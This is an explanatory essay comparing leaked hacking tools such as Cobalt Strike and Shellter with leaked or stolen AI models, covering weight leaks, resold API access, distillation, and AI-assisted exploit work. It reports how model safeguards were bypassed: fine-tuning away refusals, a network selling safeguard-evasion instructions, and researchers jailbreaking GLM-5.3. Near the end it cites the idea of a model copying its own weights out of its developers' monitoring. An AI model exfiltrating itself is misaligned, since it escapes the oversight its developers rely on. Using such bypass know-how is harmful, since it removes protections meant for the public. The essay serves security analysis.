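A rule that detects every copy of Cobalt Strike would also raise an alarm whenever a company hired testers to use it. In November 2022 Google released 165 YARA rules that largely avoided this problem. Its researchers had collected versions from 1.44 (released around 2012) to 4.7 (then the latest), according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Makes Cobalt Strike Harder To Abuse* (2022). Nearly every version had its own form of Beacon, so they could write rules for particular versions.

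Google's YARA rules for detecting Cobalt Strike left out the current version. IT World Canada's *YARA rules released to detect threat actors’ use of Cobalt Strike* reports that cracked copies are usually one release behind, whereas paying customers can update. A match with an old version was therefore a fairly good sign of piracy. In Help Net Security's *Google seeks to make Cobalt Strike useless to attackers*, Google's Greg Sinclair says the aim was to return the tool to "the domain of legitimate red teams".

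Google's rules could not catch a criminal who had cracked the newest version, and Google would have to write more as Fortra released updates. Because the rules were published, criminals could also test their files against them before an attack. But a pirate who had to rewrite Beacon to avoid detection lost much of the benefit of using a ready-made product.

### Taking away the servers

Beacon, Cobalt Strike's implant, is of little use to criminals who cannot send it commands. On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a threat-sharing association for healthcare organisations, to disrupt the servers that criminals used to control cracked copies. The three could then have internet providers take servers offline, and Microsoft could take over the criminals' domain names and internet addresses. This cut infected computers off from the people controlling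 them, even if nobody had yet found the implant.

The companies did not know who most of the criminals were. They relied partly on copyright, because the criminals had altered and copied code belonging to Microsoft and Fortra. FireEye could hardly have done the same, because it knew of no servers where anyone was running its tools, and other people had written many of those tools. The US government needed names to list when it sanctioned the exploit broker Operation Zero.

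Nobody involved thought the court order would end the problem. Microsoft said it fully expected criminals to try to rebuild. Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of Health-ISAC, hoped to slow them down, raise their costs and make them trust each other less.

Police forces joined in the following year. In the last week of June 2024, the National Crime Agency led an operation against 690 instances of Cobalt Strike at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of them (86 per cent) were offline. Police took down some of the servers. In other cases, they or private companies told the provider what a customer was running. The preparation took more than two and a half years, during which security companies shared nearly 1.2 million technical clues, such as suspicious addresses. A criminal who still had the software could set up a new server in much less time.

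### How much did pirated use fall?

In March 2025 Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80 per cent in two years. The company and its partners had seized more than 200 domains. The average time between detecting a server and taking it down was less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

ITPro noted that the 80 per cent refers to copies that Fortra and its partners observed daily, so it does not necessarily mean 80 per cent fewer attacks. Suppose criminals set up 100 servers a week and each stays online for five weeks. On any given day, about 500 are running. If takedowns cut that time to one week, only about 100 are running, a fall of 80 per cent, even though criminals are still setting up 100 a week. These numbers are invented, but Fortra was taking servers down faster, and this must account for some of the drop.

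Taking servers down sooner still makes attacks harder, since an operator may lose access to a victim before the ransomware is ready. But a week can be long enough to steal data and encrypt a network, and Fortra counts the time only from when someone detects the server. Criminals may also have become better at hiding their servers. Fortra did not publish the underlying counts in its announcement, and it has an interest in showing that the campaign worked. The direction of the change is believable, given the number of servers and domains taken down, but its size is less certain.

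### Did criminals move to other tools?

Before the court order, Help Net Security reported in November 2022 that attackers were already switching to Brute Ratel, a commercial rival to Cobalt Strike, and DeimosC2, an open-source tool, though Cobalt Strike was still very popular. Open-source tools are free to everyone, so their developers don't check licences or vet customers.

Ransomware groups can also use ordinary business software in place of hacking tools. Recorded Future (2025) reported in August that they were using AnyDesk, a remote support program, to keep their access to victims' computers, and Syteca, which companies use to monitor staff, to record keystrokes. Security software has trouble flagging such programs as malicious because a company's own IT department may have installed them.

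The same report still features Cobalt Strike prominently in its account of how attackers exploited vulnerabilities, so they had clearly not abandoned it. There seem to be no public figures for 2026 on how many attackers still use it or what the others switched to. Without them, it is impossible to tell how much the campaign reduced crime and how much it changed which software criminals use. Even switching makes their work harder, because they have to learn a new tool and give up one that came with years of guides and shared experience.

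### The Shellter leak

In 2025 criminals obtained Shellter Elite, a red-team tool, from a customer who had bought it. Testers use it to find out whether a client's defences would detect a well-hidden attack. It hides a program inside a legitimate Windows program so that security software will not recognise it. It also changes its own code from one file to the next, which defeats rules that look for fixed patterns, and checks whether a researcher is examining it.

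On 3 July 2025, Elastic Security Labs' *Taking SHELLTER* revealed that criminals had been using the tool since April. They used it to hide infostealers, programs that collect saved passwords and similar data. Three of these were Lumma, Rhadamanthys and SectopRAT (The Hacker News, 2025). According to Red Hot Cyber, the malware reached victims through phishing emails and YouTube comments.

The files contained information about the Shellter licence used to make them. The licence times matched, so Elastic's researchers suspected that all the attackers were using one leaked copy. The Shellter Project, which makes the tool, confirmed this and said the copy came from a company that had recently bought licences. In Security Affairs' *Hackers weaponize Shellter red teaming tool to spread infostealers*, the Shellter Project says its vetting had prevented any such incident since February 2023. Vetting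 can establish that a buyer is a real security company, but not that it will keep the software safe. Shellter's licence data, like the customer numbers in Hacking Team's spyware, helps to trace a leaked copy but doesn't stop it running.

Shellter's developers called Elastic reckless and unprofessional for publishing its report without telling them first. SecurityWeek reported that the developers said they could identify the customer whose copy leaked only after the report came out and Elastic gave them samples. They had noticed earlier that Elastic's products were detecting files made with Shellter Elite, and had delayed a new release to make changes to it. If they had released it on schedule, that customer might have received it too.

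The complaint is partly justified, because only Shellter could match the licence data to a customer, and a private message would have let it do so sooner. Tom's Hardware dates the first attacks to late April, so Elastic cannot have known for much more than two months and may have known for far less, though some outlets said it had kept quiet for months. An early warning would have done little for people already receiving the malware, because cutting off the customer would not have disabled the criminals' copy.

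Shellter has since released an update, but criminals could keep using the copy they already had. Elastic's response was more useful against that copy. Elastic released an unpacker with its report, a program that removes Shellter's disguise so that analysts can examine the malware underneath.

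## AI models that leaked and what people did with them

A stolen AI model, like a leaked copy of Shellter, keeps working on the computers of whoever has it. But most people who use a leading model never receive its weights. They send requests over the internet to the company's computers, which run the model. An outsider can therefore take something valuable without copying the model, either by using someone else's account or by collecting enough answers to train another model to imitate it. News reports often call all of this "model theft", although the owner can do much more about some kinds than others.

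A company that runs a model itself can refuse any request, cancel accounts, block users and keep records of what people asked for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns.

Someone who has a model's weights can run it without an account or an internet connection. The owner can't see what this person asks the model to do, and the owner's later safety fixes don't reach the copy. The person can also train the model further so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Three leaks of weights between 2022 and 2024 show what people do with such copies, though all three models were far weaker than today's best.

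### NovelAI's image model

NovelAI sells subscriptions to AI tools for writing stories and making pictures. In early October 2022 it launched an image generator based on Stable Diffusion, a model anyone could download, which NovelAI had trained further on anime-style art. On 6 October, someone broke into the company's code repositories. The model's weights soon appeared as a torrent, a download that users pass directly to one another, so there is no central server to shut down.

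People were running the model within days. They already had free programs for Stable Diffusion, and NovelAI's version had much the same structure.

Hobbyists also mixed the leaked weights into new models. If two models have the same structure, a user can merge them on a home computer by averaging their weights, without any training. The new model behaves somewhat like both originals, but its file matches neither, so comparing hashes won't reveal where it came from. Users widely believe that Anything V3, a popular anime model from November 2022, contained NovelAI's weights, and that many later models descended from it. Few of the people who made those models documented what they had used.

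GitHub (2022) recorded a takedown notice from NovelAI on 30 November, almost eight weeks after the break-in. Before disabling anything, GitHub contacted owners of the affected repositories and gave them a chance to make changes. The notice could not affect the torrent or merged models on other websites.

The leak most clearly harmed NovelAI itself, because people could use its model without subscribing. The company does not seem to have published an estimate of its losses. Some people use image models to make abusive pictures, but there is no good way to separate those that depended on this leak from those that people could have made with Stable Diffusion anyway.

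### Meta's LLaMA

On 24 February 2023 Meta began offering LLaMA, a family of language models in four sizes, to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of the whole package on the forum 4chan. According to gHacks' *Brace for impact*, by the next day one user had the smallest model running in about 22 GB of graphics memory, little enough to fit on a high-end gaming card.

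Meta had sent the weights to many outsiders, any one of whom could have leaked them. Nobody is known to have broken into the company. In a statement quoted by Boughedda, Meta did not deny the leak and said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process".

According to *Runaway LLaMA*, users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and Meta filed takedown requests. Meta (2023) sent one to GitHub on 20 March, and GitHub applied it to a network of 403 linked repositories. By then the torrent had been available for 17 days. CyberScoop reported that someone had proposed adding a link to the torrent on Meta's GitHub page.

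Programmers soon got LLaMA running on ordinary laptops. Ten days after the leak, researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model that followed instructions much like a chatbot. They trained it on 52,000 examples written by one of OpenAI's models, at a total cost of less than $600. But academics could get LLaMA with Meta's permission, so Alpaca is poor evidence of what the leak made possible.

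In June 2023, two US senators warned Meta that criminals could use its leaked model for spam, fraud and malware. There seems to be no well-documented case of serious harm that depended on a leaked copy.

Such a case would be hard to prove, because in July 2023 Meta released a better model, Llama 2, which anyone could download and most businesses could use. Fraudsters then no longer needed the leaked model, and messages written with the two models look much alike. The leak therefore gave unapproved users a head start of about four and a half months. That may overstate its effect, since other organisations were releasing open models during the same period.

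The leak may have encouraged Meta to release Llama 2 so freely, since Meta had already failed to keep the first version among researchers. But the company had described the original LLaMA as a step towards "further democratizing access" to AI research, so it might have done the same without the leak.

### A Mistral model called "miqu"

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model to Hugging Face, according to *Where does Miqu come from?* (Gao, 2024). A link appeared on 4chan the same day. The Decoder reported that people who tried the model found it matched or beat Mixtral, the French company Mistral's best open model, in most tests, and that in one test only GPT-4 did better.

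VentureBeat reported that some users suspected Mistral itself had leaked the model, since the company was known for releasing models with little notice. In a post on 31 January, reproduced by TechBriefly (2024), its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He described the model as an old one that Mistral had retrained for a few selected customers from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released after its own leak.

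The customer's copy was quantised, meaning that someone had rounded the weights to make the file smaller. Quantising makes a model easier to run but slightly less accurate and harder to train further. Within days another user converted the files back to a format suitable for training. The conversion did not restore the original precision, but hobbyists still used the result to build new models, such as Midnight Miqu.

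The copy also carried a watermark, which can help an owner identify whose copy leaked, as the licence data did for Shellter. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution", but did not publicly demand that Hugging Face remove the files. Nobody seems to have documented any harm from miqu, and Mistral probably lost little, because it already had newer models.

### Has anyone stolen a leading laboratory's weights?

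Companies have since released many capable models openly, so people have less reason to pirate an ordinary one. A thief would gain most from the strongest models, which companies run only on servers they own or rent. As of early December 2026, no leading laboratory appears to have publicly confirmed that anyone has stolen the weights of such a model.

Outsiders have reached other parts of a laboratory's systems. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting team, told Anthropic that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for reporting flaws. The researchers saw meeting records, salary details and internal chats about advanced models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*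 (2026) ("AI start-up founded by former DOGE members says it broke into Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours").

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers got into limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said they had not touched model weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with its models. According to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, then got in through another company's commercial product. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access that day.

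Cathedral called this a wake-up call for American business, while Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications and had not disclosed everything it did. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the coding company Cognition, reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. Copying weights would still be much harder than getting into a personnel system, because weights are very large files that a company can keep on separate machines.

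A packaging error in March 2026 had also exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The leak contained no weights, but takedowns again had limited effect. Anthropic had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed from GitHub, yet one programmer used AI to rewrite the code in other programming languages and kept that version online, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reports.

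No theft of model weights has been confirmed, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened. A spy agency that copied a model would want to keep it secret, and the laboratory might not notice the theft or might choose not to announce it. For years, nobody outside the agencies involved knew that APT31 had copied an NSA exploit.

### Strangers using a restricted model

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later built working exploits from Firefox and Windows patches. The companies were supposed to use it to strengthen their security before Anthropic released such a model more widely. On the day Anthropic announced this, members of a private group on the chat service Discord began using the model too. They guessed its web address and got in through a contractor's systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained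 access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through one of its suppliers and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The group had reportedly used the model ever since, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Fortune (2026) reported on it on 23 April. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable.

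Anthropic later described a similar case in a risk report. For several weeks, outsiders could reach some of its models through a contractor. For about two of those weeks, they could also reach Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block dangerous requests about biology. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed off the access the same day. Nobody took any model weights. This may be the same incident, since about two weeks also passed between the launch and the first news reports.

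Both accounts show the advantage and the main limit of keeping a model's weights private. Anthropic could end the access within hours, but only after learning about it. It also could not take back anything the users had already obtained, such as a working exploit if they had asked for one.

### Reselling stolen access

Criminals have made money by using other people's accounts for commercial AI models. A program usually gets access to such a model with an API key, a long string of characters that works like a password. Customers sometimes leave their keys in files they publish online. Anyone who finds a key can use the model, and the customer normally gets the bill.

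In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' keys to create forbidden content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft traced this to a network it calls Storm-2139, whose members had collected the keys from public websites. Some members wrote the tools, and others sold access at various prices, with instructions for getting around the safeguards. The buyers mostly made sexual images, including fake ones of celebrities who had not consented.

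*Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme* (Schneier, 2025) describes how buyers sent their requests to a server run by the network. The server made the requests look ordinary, added a stolen key and passed them to Microsoft, so buyers did not need to handle the keys themselves. Because the models ran on Microsoft's computers, the network needed neither the weights nor expensive hardware.

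Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and a federal court in Virginia let it seize a website the network depended on. When the court papers became public in January, members blamed one another online, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. One tipster claimed that a single relay server had more than 3,500 users, though nobody has confirmed the number. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft then named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

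Microsoft could not end the trade by cancelling its keys, because sellers could look for more keys and use other companies' models. Microsoft said in its complaint that one defendant had a relay for Google's cloud service, with what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

By late 2026 people were using resold access for hacking as well. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, about attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs, originally built for security testing, let an AI model carry out an attack step by step. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, it said attackers' costs had fallen largely because they could combine the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal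 API resellers".

Attackers reportedly used Artex, one of these frameworks, to break into the European Commission in October. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting was new, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It did not say how many attackers used resold access. If a laboratory shut out every reseller, some of those attackers could switch to an open model, and nobody could cut off their access to it.

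### Training a model on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a model large numbers of questions and trains a second model on the answers. Laboratories do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, and Stanford researchers did it openly to make Alpaca. Disputes arise when a competitor does it against the owner's terms of use. The competitor doesn't get the original weights and still needs a model to train and hardware to train it on, but it can save much of the work of producing good training examples.

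In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so companies there need intermediaries to access it. Some of the demand for resold access may come from developers who want training data.

In September, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six companies based in China of using large-scale distillation to copy abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). None of the six companies seems to have replied publicly.

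DeepSeek did answer an earlier accusation from OpenAI, which said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers of their paper on the R1 model, published in *Nature* that September, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that the model R1 was built on had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by other companies' AI.

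The reply is plausible, because a model trained on text from the web can end up imitating another model's output without anyone intending it. Thousands of fraudulent accounts would be harder to explain innocently. They would show that a company collected answers, but not how much those answers improved its own model. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the companies they accuse.

Laboratories can make imitation harder by closing suspicious accounts and by hiding the model's full reasoning, which is especially useful for training. Hiding the reasoning can fail too. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) reported that researchers had found a flaw in an OpenAI service that let them move hidden reasoning from one model to another. A laboratory can fix such a flaw and stop further collection, but it cannot take back the answers a competitor already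 has or switch off a model trained on them.

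## Where stolen AI models resemble stolen exploits and where they differ

When a thief copies an exploit or a model, the owner keeps the original but cannot delete the copy. But an exploit works on one kind of device and fails once that device is patched, whereas a model can help with many tasks, including writing new exploits, and no patch can stop it from running.

### Copying and altering the weights

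The leading laboratories keep the size of their models secret, so the best guide to it is the largest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tunguz. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, seven times the size of the Hacking Team archive. They would still fit on a portable hard drive, and a thief with a one-gigabit connection could download them in a little over six hours.

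Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, argues that the large size of model weights gives defenders an opportunity. Hardly anyone needs direct access to the weights, even inside a laboratory, so a company can limit how fast data leaves the data centre. At one megabyte a second, copying 2.8 terabytes would take 32 days, while copying an exploit kit of a few megabytes would take seconds. But the limit only slows the first theft. Once the weights are outside, people can share them, as they did with Meta's LLaMA.

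Changing what a stolen model will do takes less understanding than changing an exploit. To make the NSA's firewall exploit work on newer software, Silent Signal's researchers had to find the right memory addresses. A thief can stop a model refusing requests by training it further on examples of it complying, without understanding its weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that such changes are often easy. Making the model more capable is much harder, because it takes the data, expertise and computing power that the thief avoided paying for.

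### What one copy costs to run

The computers that run a model must hold all its weights in fast memory, plus the text they are working on. Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?* explains that this determines how many expensive AI chips each copy needs. The example below rests on these assumptions:

- The large model has 2.8 trillion weights, like Kimi K3. The small one has 320 billion, like GLM-5.3 Flash from the Chinese company Z.ai.
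- Each weight takes up one byte, or half a byte if the thief rounds the weights to save space, as someone had done with the leaked Mistral model.
- The text in progress needs a quarter as much memory as the weights.
- The thief rents chips with 192 GB of memory each, at $4 an hour, for a whole month. The large model runs on servers of eight chips.

| | Large model | Large model, rounded | Small model, rounded |
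|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB | 160 GB |
| Memory needed | 3.5 TB | 1.75 TB | 200 GB |
| Chips rented | 24 | 16 | 2 |
| Cost per month | $70,000 | $47,000 | $5,800 |

A ransomware gang could afford to run the large model. The $140,000 that WannaCry's victims paid would run the rounded version for three months, and a gang would pay about $2,600 a month for 40 hours of use. Few individuals could afford to run the large model all the time, but many could afford the small one. A state could run a thousand copies of the rounded version for $47 million a month, if it could get 16,000 chips. Each copy can serve several people at once, because a server can process their requests together.

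*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the most capable open-weight models mainly help well-resourced attackers, because running them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. A stolen model could be even harder to run. Developers of open-weight models usually make sure that common software can run them, but a laboratory may have built a private model for its own software, which the thief would also have to steal or replace. Someone who rents chips to run the model also leaves a record with the provider, which can cut them off, as providers did with many Cobalt Strike servers.

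The thousands of people who downloaded the Shadow Brokers' files needed only an ordinary computer. A stolen AI model would need more powerful hardware, which would slow its spread even if someone published it.

Most criminals would do better with an open-weight model. AISI tests models on a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It estimated that one long attempt with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $46, so the monthly rent for the rounded model would buy about 1,000 attempts. But GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through, so an attacker who needed to complete the attack might still want a better model.

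### How long a stolen model stays ahead

A stolen model loses its advantage when people can download an equally good one for free. Several groups estimated in 2026 how long that takes:

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

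The May estimate is from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and covers models released since January. That gap was about the same as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the October figure, for GLM-5.3. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It warned that the narrower gap in 2026 did not show whether open-weight models would soon match the unusually large improvements in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, tested GLM-5.2 and judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

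By the October estimate, someone who stole a leading model on the day of its release would have six or seven months before a free model could hack equally well. If the thief needed three months to get it running, only three or four would remain. Stealing the model four months before its launch would extend the lead to ten or eleven months.

These figures hold only if companies keep publishing the weights of their best models. Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If Z.ai and its rivals stopped publishing their best models, a stolen model could stay ahead of public ones much longer.

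Stolen exploits and stolen models also lose value differently. An exploit is useless against a patched phone, but an old model can still do everything it could do on the day of the theft. Its thief does lose the advantage over people who stole nothing. The model may also become less useful for hacking as defenders use newer models to fix the flaws it could find, but it would still write fraudulent emails just as well.

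### Detection and the owner's response

Each use of an exploit gives others a chance to copy it, as happened with DarkSword, but a stolen model stays on the thief's computers. Victims receive only the model's output, such as an email or an exploit, and can't rebuild the model from that. The owner would also have trouble recognising its model from a few attacks.

Marking the weights helps only a little, because a thief can remove many kinds of mark by training the model further. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests training the model to react to a secret phrase. If someone offered a suspicious model to the public, the owner could send it the phrase and see whether it reacted. The owner could not test a copy that a government kept on its own network.

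After a theft, the laboratory could release a better model, which would draw customers away from anyone selling access to the stolen one. It could also warn the makers of vulnerable software, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. Unlike the NSA, which had one flaw to report, the laboratory would not know which flaws the thief was going to find, but it could use its own copy of the model to search for them.

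Anthropic has already tried something similar as a precaution, through Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has noted that the bottleneck is now patching vulnerabilities quickly enough rather than finding them.

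Because a laboratory can do so little after a theft, preventing one matters more. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes hardware that would protect model weights even from highly capable attackers. Brundage wrote that existing protections of this kind could not yet handle models as large as the ones companies run for customers.

### Who would steal a model, and would it spread?

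Banerjee doubts that a thief could make much money by selling public access to a stolen model, since the original company could run it more cheaply. A government would gain more, especially from an unreleased model that sped up its own AI research. The government would also have good reason to keep the theft secret, because publishing the weights would help its rivals and could cause a diplomatic crisis. Theft by a government is therefore the least likely to spread the model further. Another agency could still steal the model from the first thief, but it would have to break into the computers that held it.

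An insider might sell a model's weights, as Peter Williams sold his employer's exploits. Banerjee suggests that a government might pay more than $100 million, but doubts that the weights would be worth that much if free models were only a few months behind. Unlike an exploit, a stolen model can't be disabled by a patch once its use is discovered, so its seller might prefer to sell it to several buyers quickly, before free models catch up. Each buyer could then resell or leak it.

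A group that opposed secrecy, or wanted to hurt the company, might publish the stolen weights. This would spread them fastest, and nobody could recall them. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and distribute the result widely. Hobbyists would probably make smaller versions for cheaper machines, as they did with earlier leaks. The company would at least learn of the theft from the publication.

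Banerjee also lists the model itself as a possible thief, since it might copy its weights to computers that its developers do not monitor. This kind of thief has no equivalent among exploits. A worm also copies itself, but it follows fixed instructions, while a model could look for its own way to escape.

### Is it worth guarding the weights?

Much of the current debate goes back to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which described weights as the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work. Developers spend huge sums on data, algorithms and computing to produce them, and a thief would get the result without paying for any of it. The report identified 38 ways of attacking weights and defined five levels of security, for threats ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive was a co-author, summarises the report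 under the same title.

A laboratory can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but not the know-how behind them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that researchers can give away a valuable method in a casual conversation. Weights differ from know-how much as exploit code differs from a hacking technique. Stolen weights are one finished model, while a rival who learns a better training method can use it in every later model, so the method may remain useful long after the weights are out of date.

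The security engineer Alec Muffett thinks guarding weights will become less important. His *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* compares it to failed attempts to control cryptography, copied music and the source code of the Unix operating system. Brundage prefers to compare weights to the private keys that protect internet traffic. Some of these keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, and their owners routinely keep them safe. Muffett's comparison fits a model after someone has published it. Until then, weights are more like keys, because only a few people need to handle them, whereas millions of people already had copies of the music.

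Others accept that guarding weights can work but question how much it achieves. Just Security argues that restricting a model only delays the spread of its capabilities, since Chinese companies have repeatedly matched leading American models within months, partly by distilling them. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that the effort to keep models from attackers may take money and attention away from fixing weak computer systems. Both objections are reasonable, but neither shows that the delay is worthless, since the owners of those systems could patch many flaws in six months.

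Free models already give criminals much of what they would want from a stolen one. In June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work with Anthropic, used simple methods to bypass the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The programmer jyn agrees with Anthropic's warning about free rival models but points out that the company has a financial motive to give it.

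In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that most criminals are not held back by one missing tool, and that a private AI model could help them with many parts of an attack. An exploit gets them into a computer, but a model could also help them explore the network, stay in it and choose what to steal. Past exploit leaks are therefore weak evidence of how much harm a stolen model could do.

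War on the Rocks goes further and calls Mythos Anthropic's "nuclear moment", because it could give almost anyone a power to coerce that only the strongest governments used to have. The comparison overstates how long such a power would stay exclusive or unanswered. Defenders can use the same models to fix the flaws that attackers need, and nuclear weapons offer no equivalent defense. The comparison also understates how easily a model spreads, since a model can be downloaded, unlike a bomb.

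### AI can shorten the work of adapting exploits

A model can also make leaked exploits more useful by adapting them to other versions of the software they target. Nobody seems to have published a test of how quickly a model could update a leaked kit like DarkSword, but several experiments have measured similar work.

The closest test is by the security researcher Sean Heelan, who had AI systems exploit one previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript, under different sets of protections. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.2 shows how AI can generate real-world cyber exploits* reports that the system based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 completed every task, while the one based on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 failed two. Together they produced more than 40 working exploits. The test suggests that a model can rework an attack when the protections change, though QuickJS is much simpler than a browser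 or an iPhone.

Other experiments started from a patch. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on Firefox, Mythos Preview produced its first program that triggered a patched flaw in about 12 minutes. Such fixes reached users in a release a median of 19 days after they were published. In the Windows tests, Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14 flaws that Microsoft thought attackers were unlikely or less likely to exploit. Humans had been much slower. In a 2020 study by the security firm Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 patched flaws.

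By October 2026 a free model could do similar work. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer, and it succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers described the task to the model as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them.

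The low cost per attack excludes preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, and about as much on Google's Chrome without breaking into it. The attacks on the newest versions of Firefox also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

An attacker with such a model may need less skill to update a leaked exploit, so an incomplete leak could become dangerous sooner. The attacker may also need leaked code less. Even stolen zero-days would lose some of their value if models could find the same flaws.

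### AI companies now hold undisclosed flaws

AI models are already good at finding flaws. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Anthropic had also used Claude to find more than 500 zero-days in open-source software. It reported the Firefox flaws to Mozilla, which delivered fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Ament and colleagues likewise published their Firefox results only after Mozilla had fixed the second flaw.

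Laboratories that report flaws in this way have a different aim from the NSA, which kept EternalBlue for its own use. But until a flaw is patched, both hold knowledge that would let a thief attack even people who have installed every update. If models find flaws faster than programmers can fix them, the list of unpatched flaws grows. Someone who broke into a laboratory might find that list more useful than the model's weights, and it would be far smaller and require no special hardware to use.

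Attacks on cryptography are harder to disclose, but the two that Anthropic published in July 2026 put nobody in immediate danger because neither affected systems in use. Mythos Preview had helped Anthropic's researchers find both. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used encryption method.

The companies treated their next discoveries differently. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had helped their researchers find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, Anthropic, 2026). They had found the weaknesses separately, reported them to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They did not name the affected methods, and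 said they would not publish how or exactly when they had found the weaknesses.

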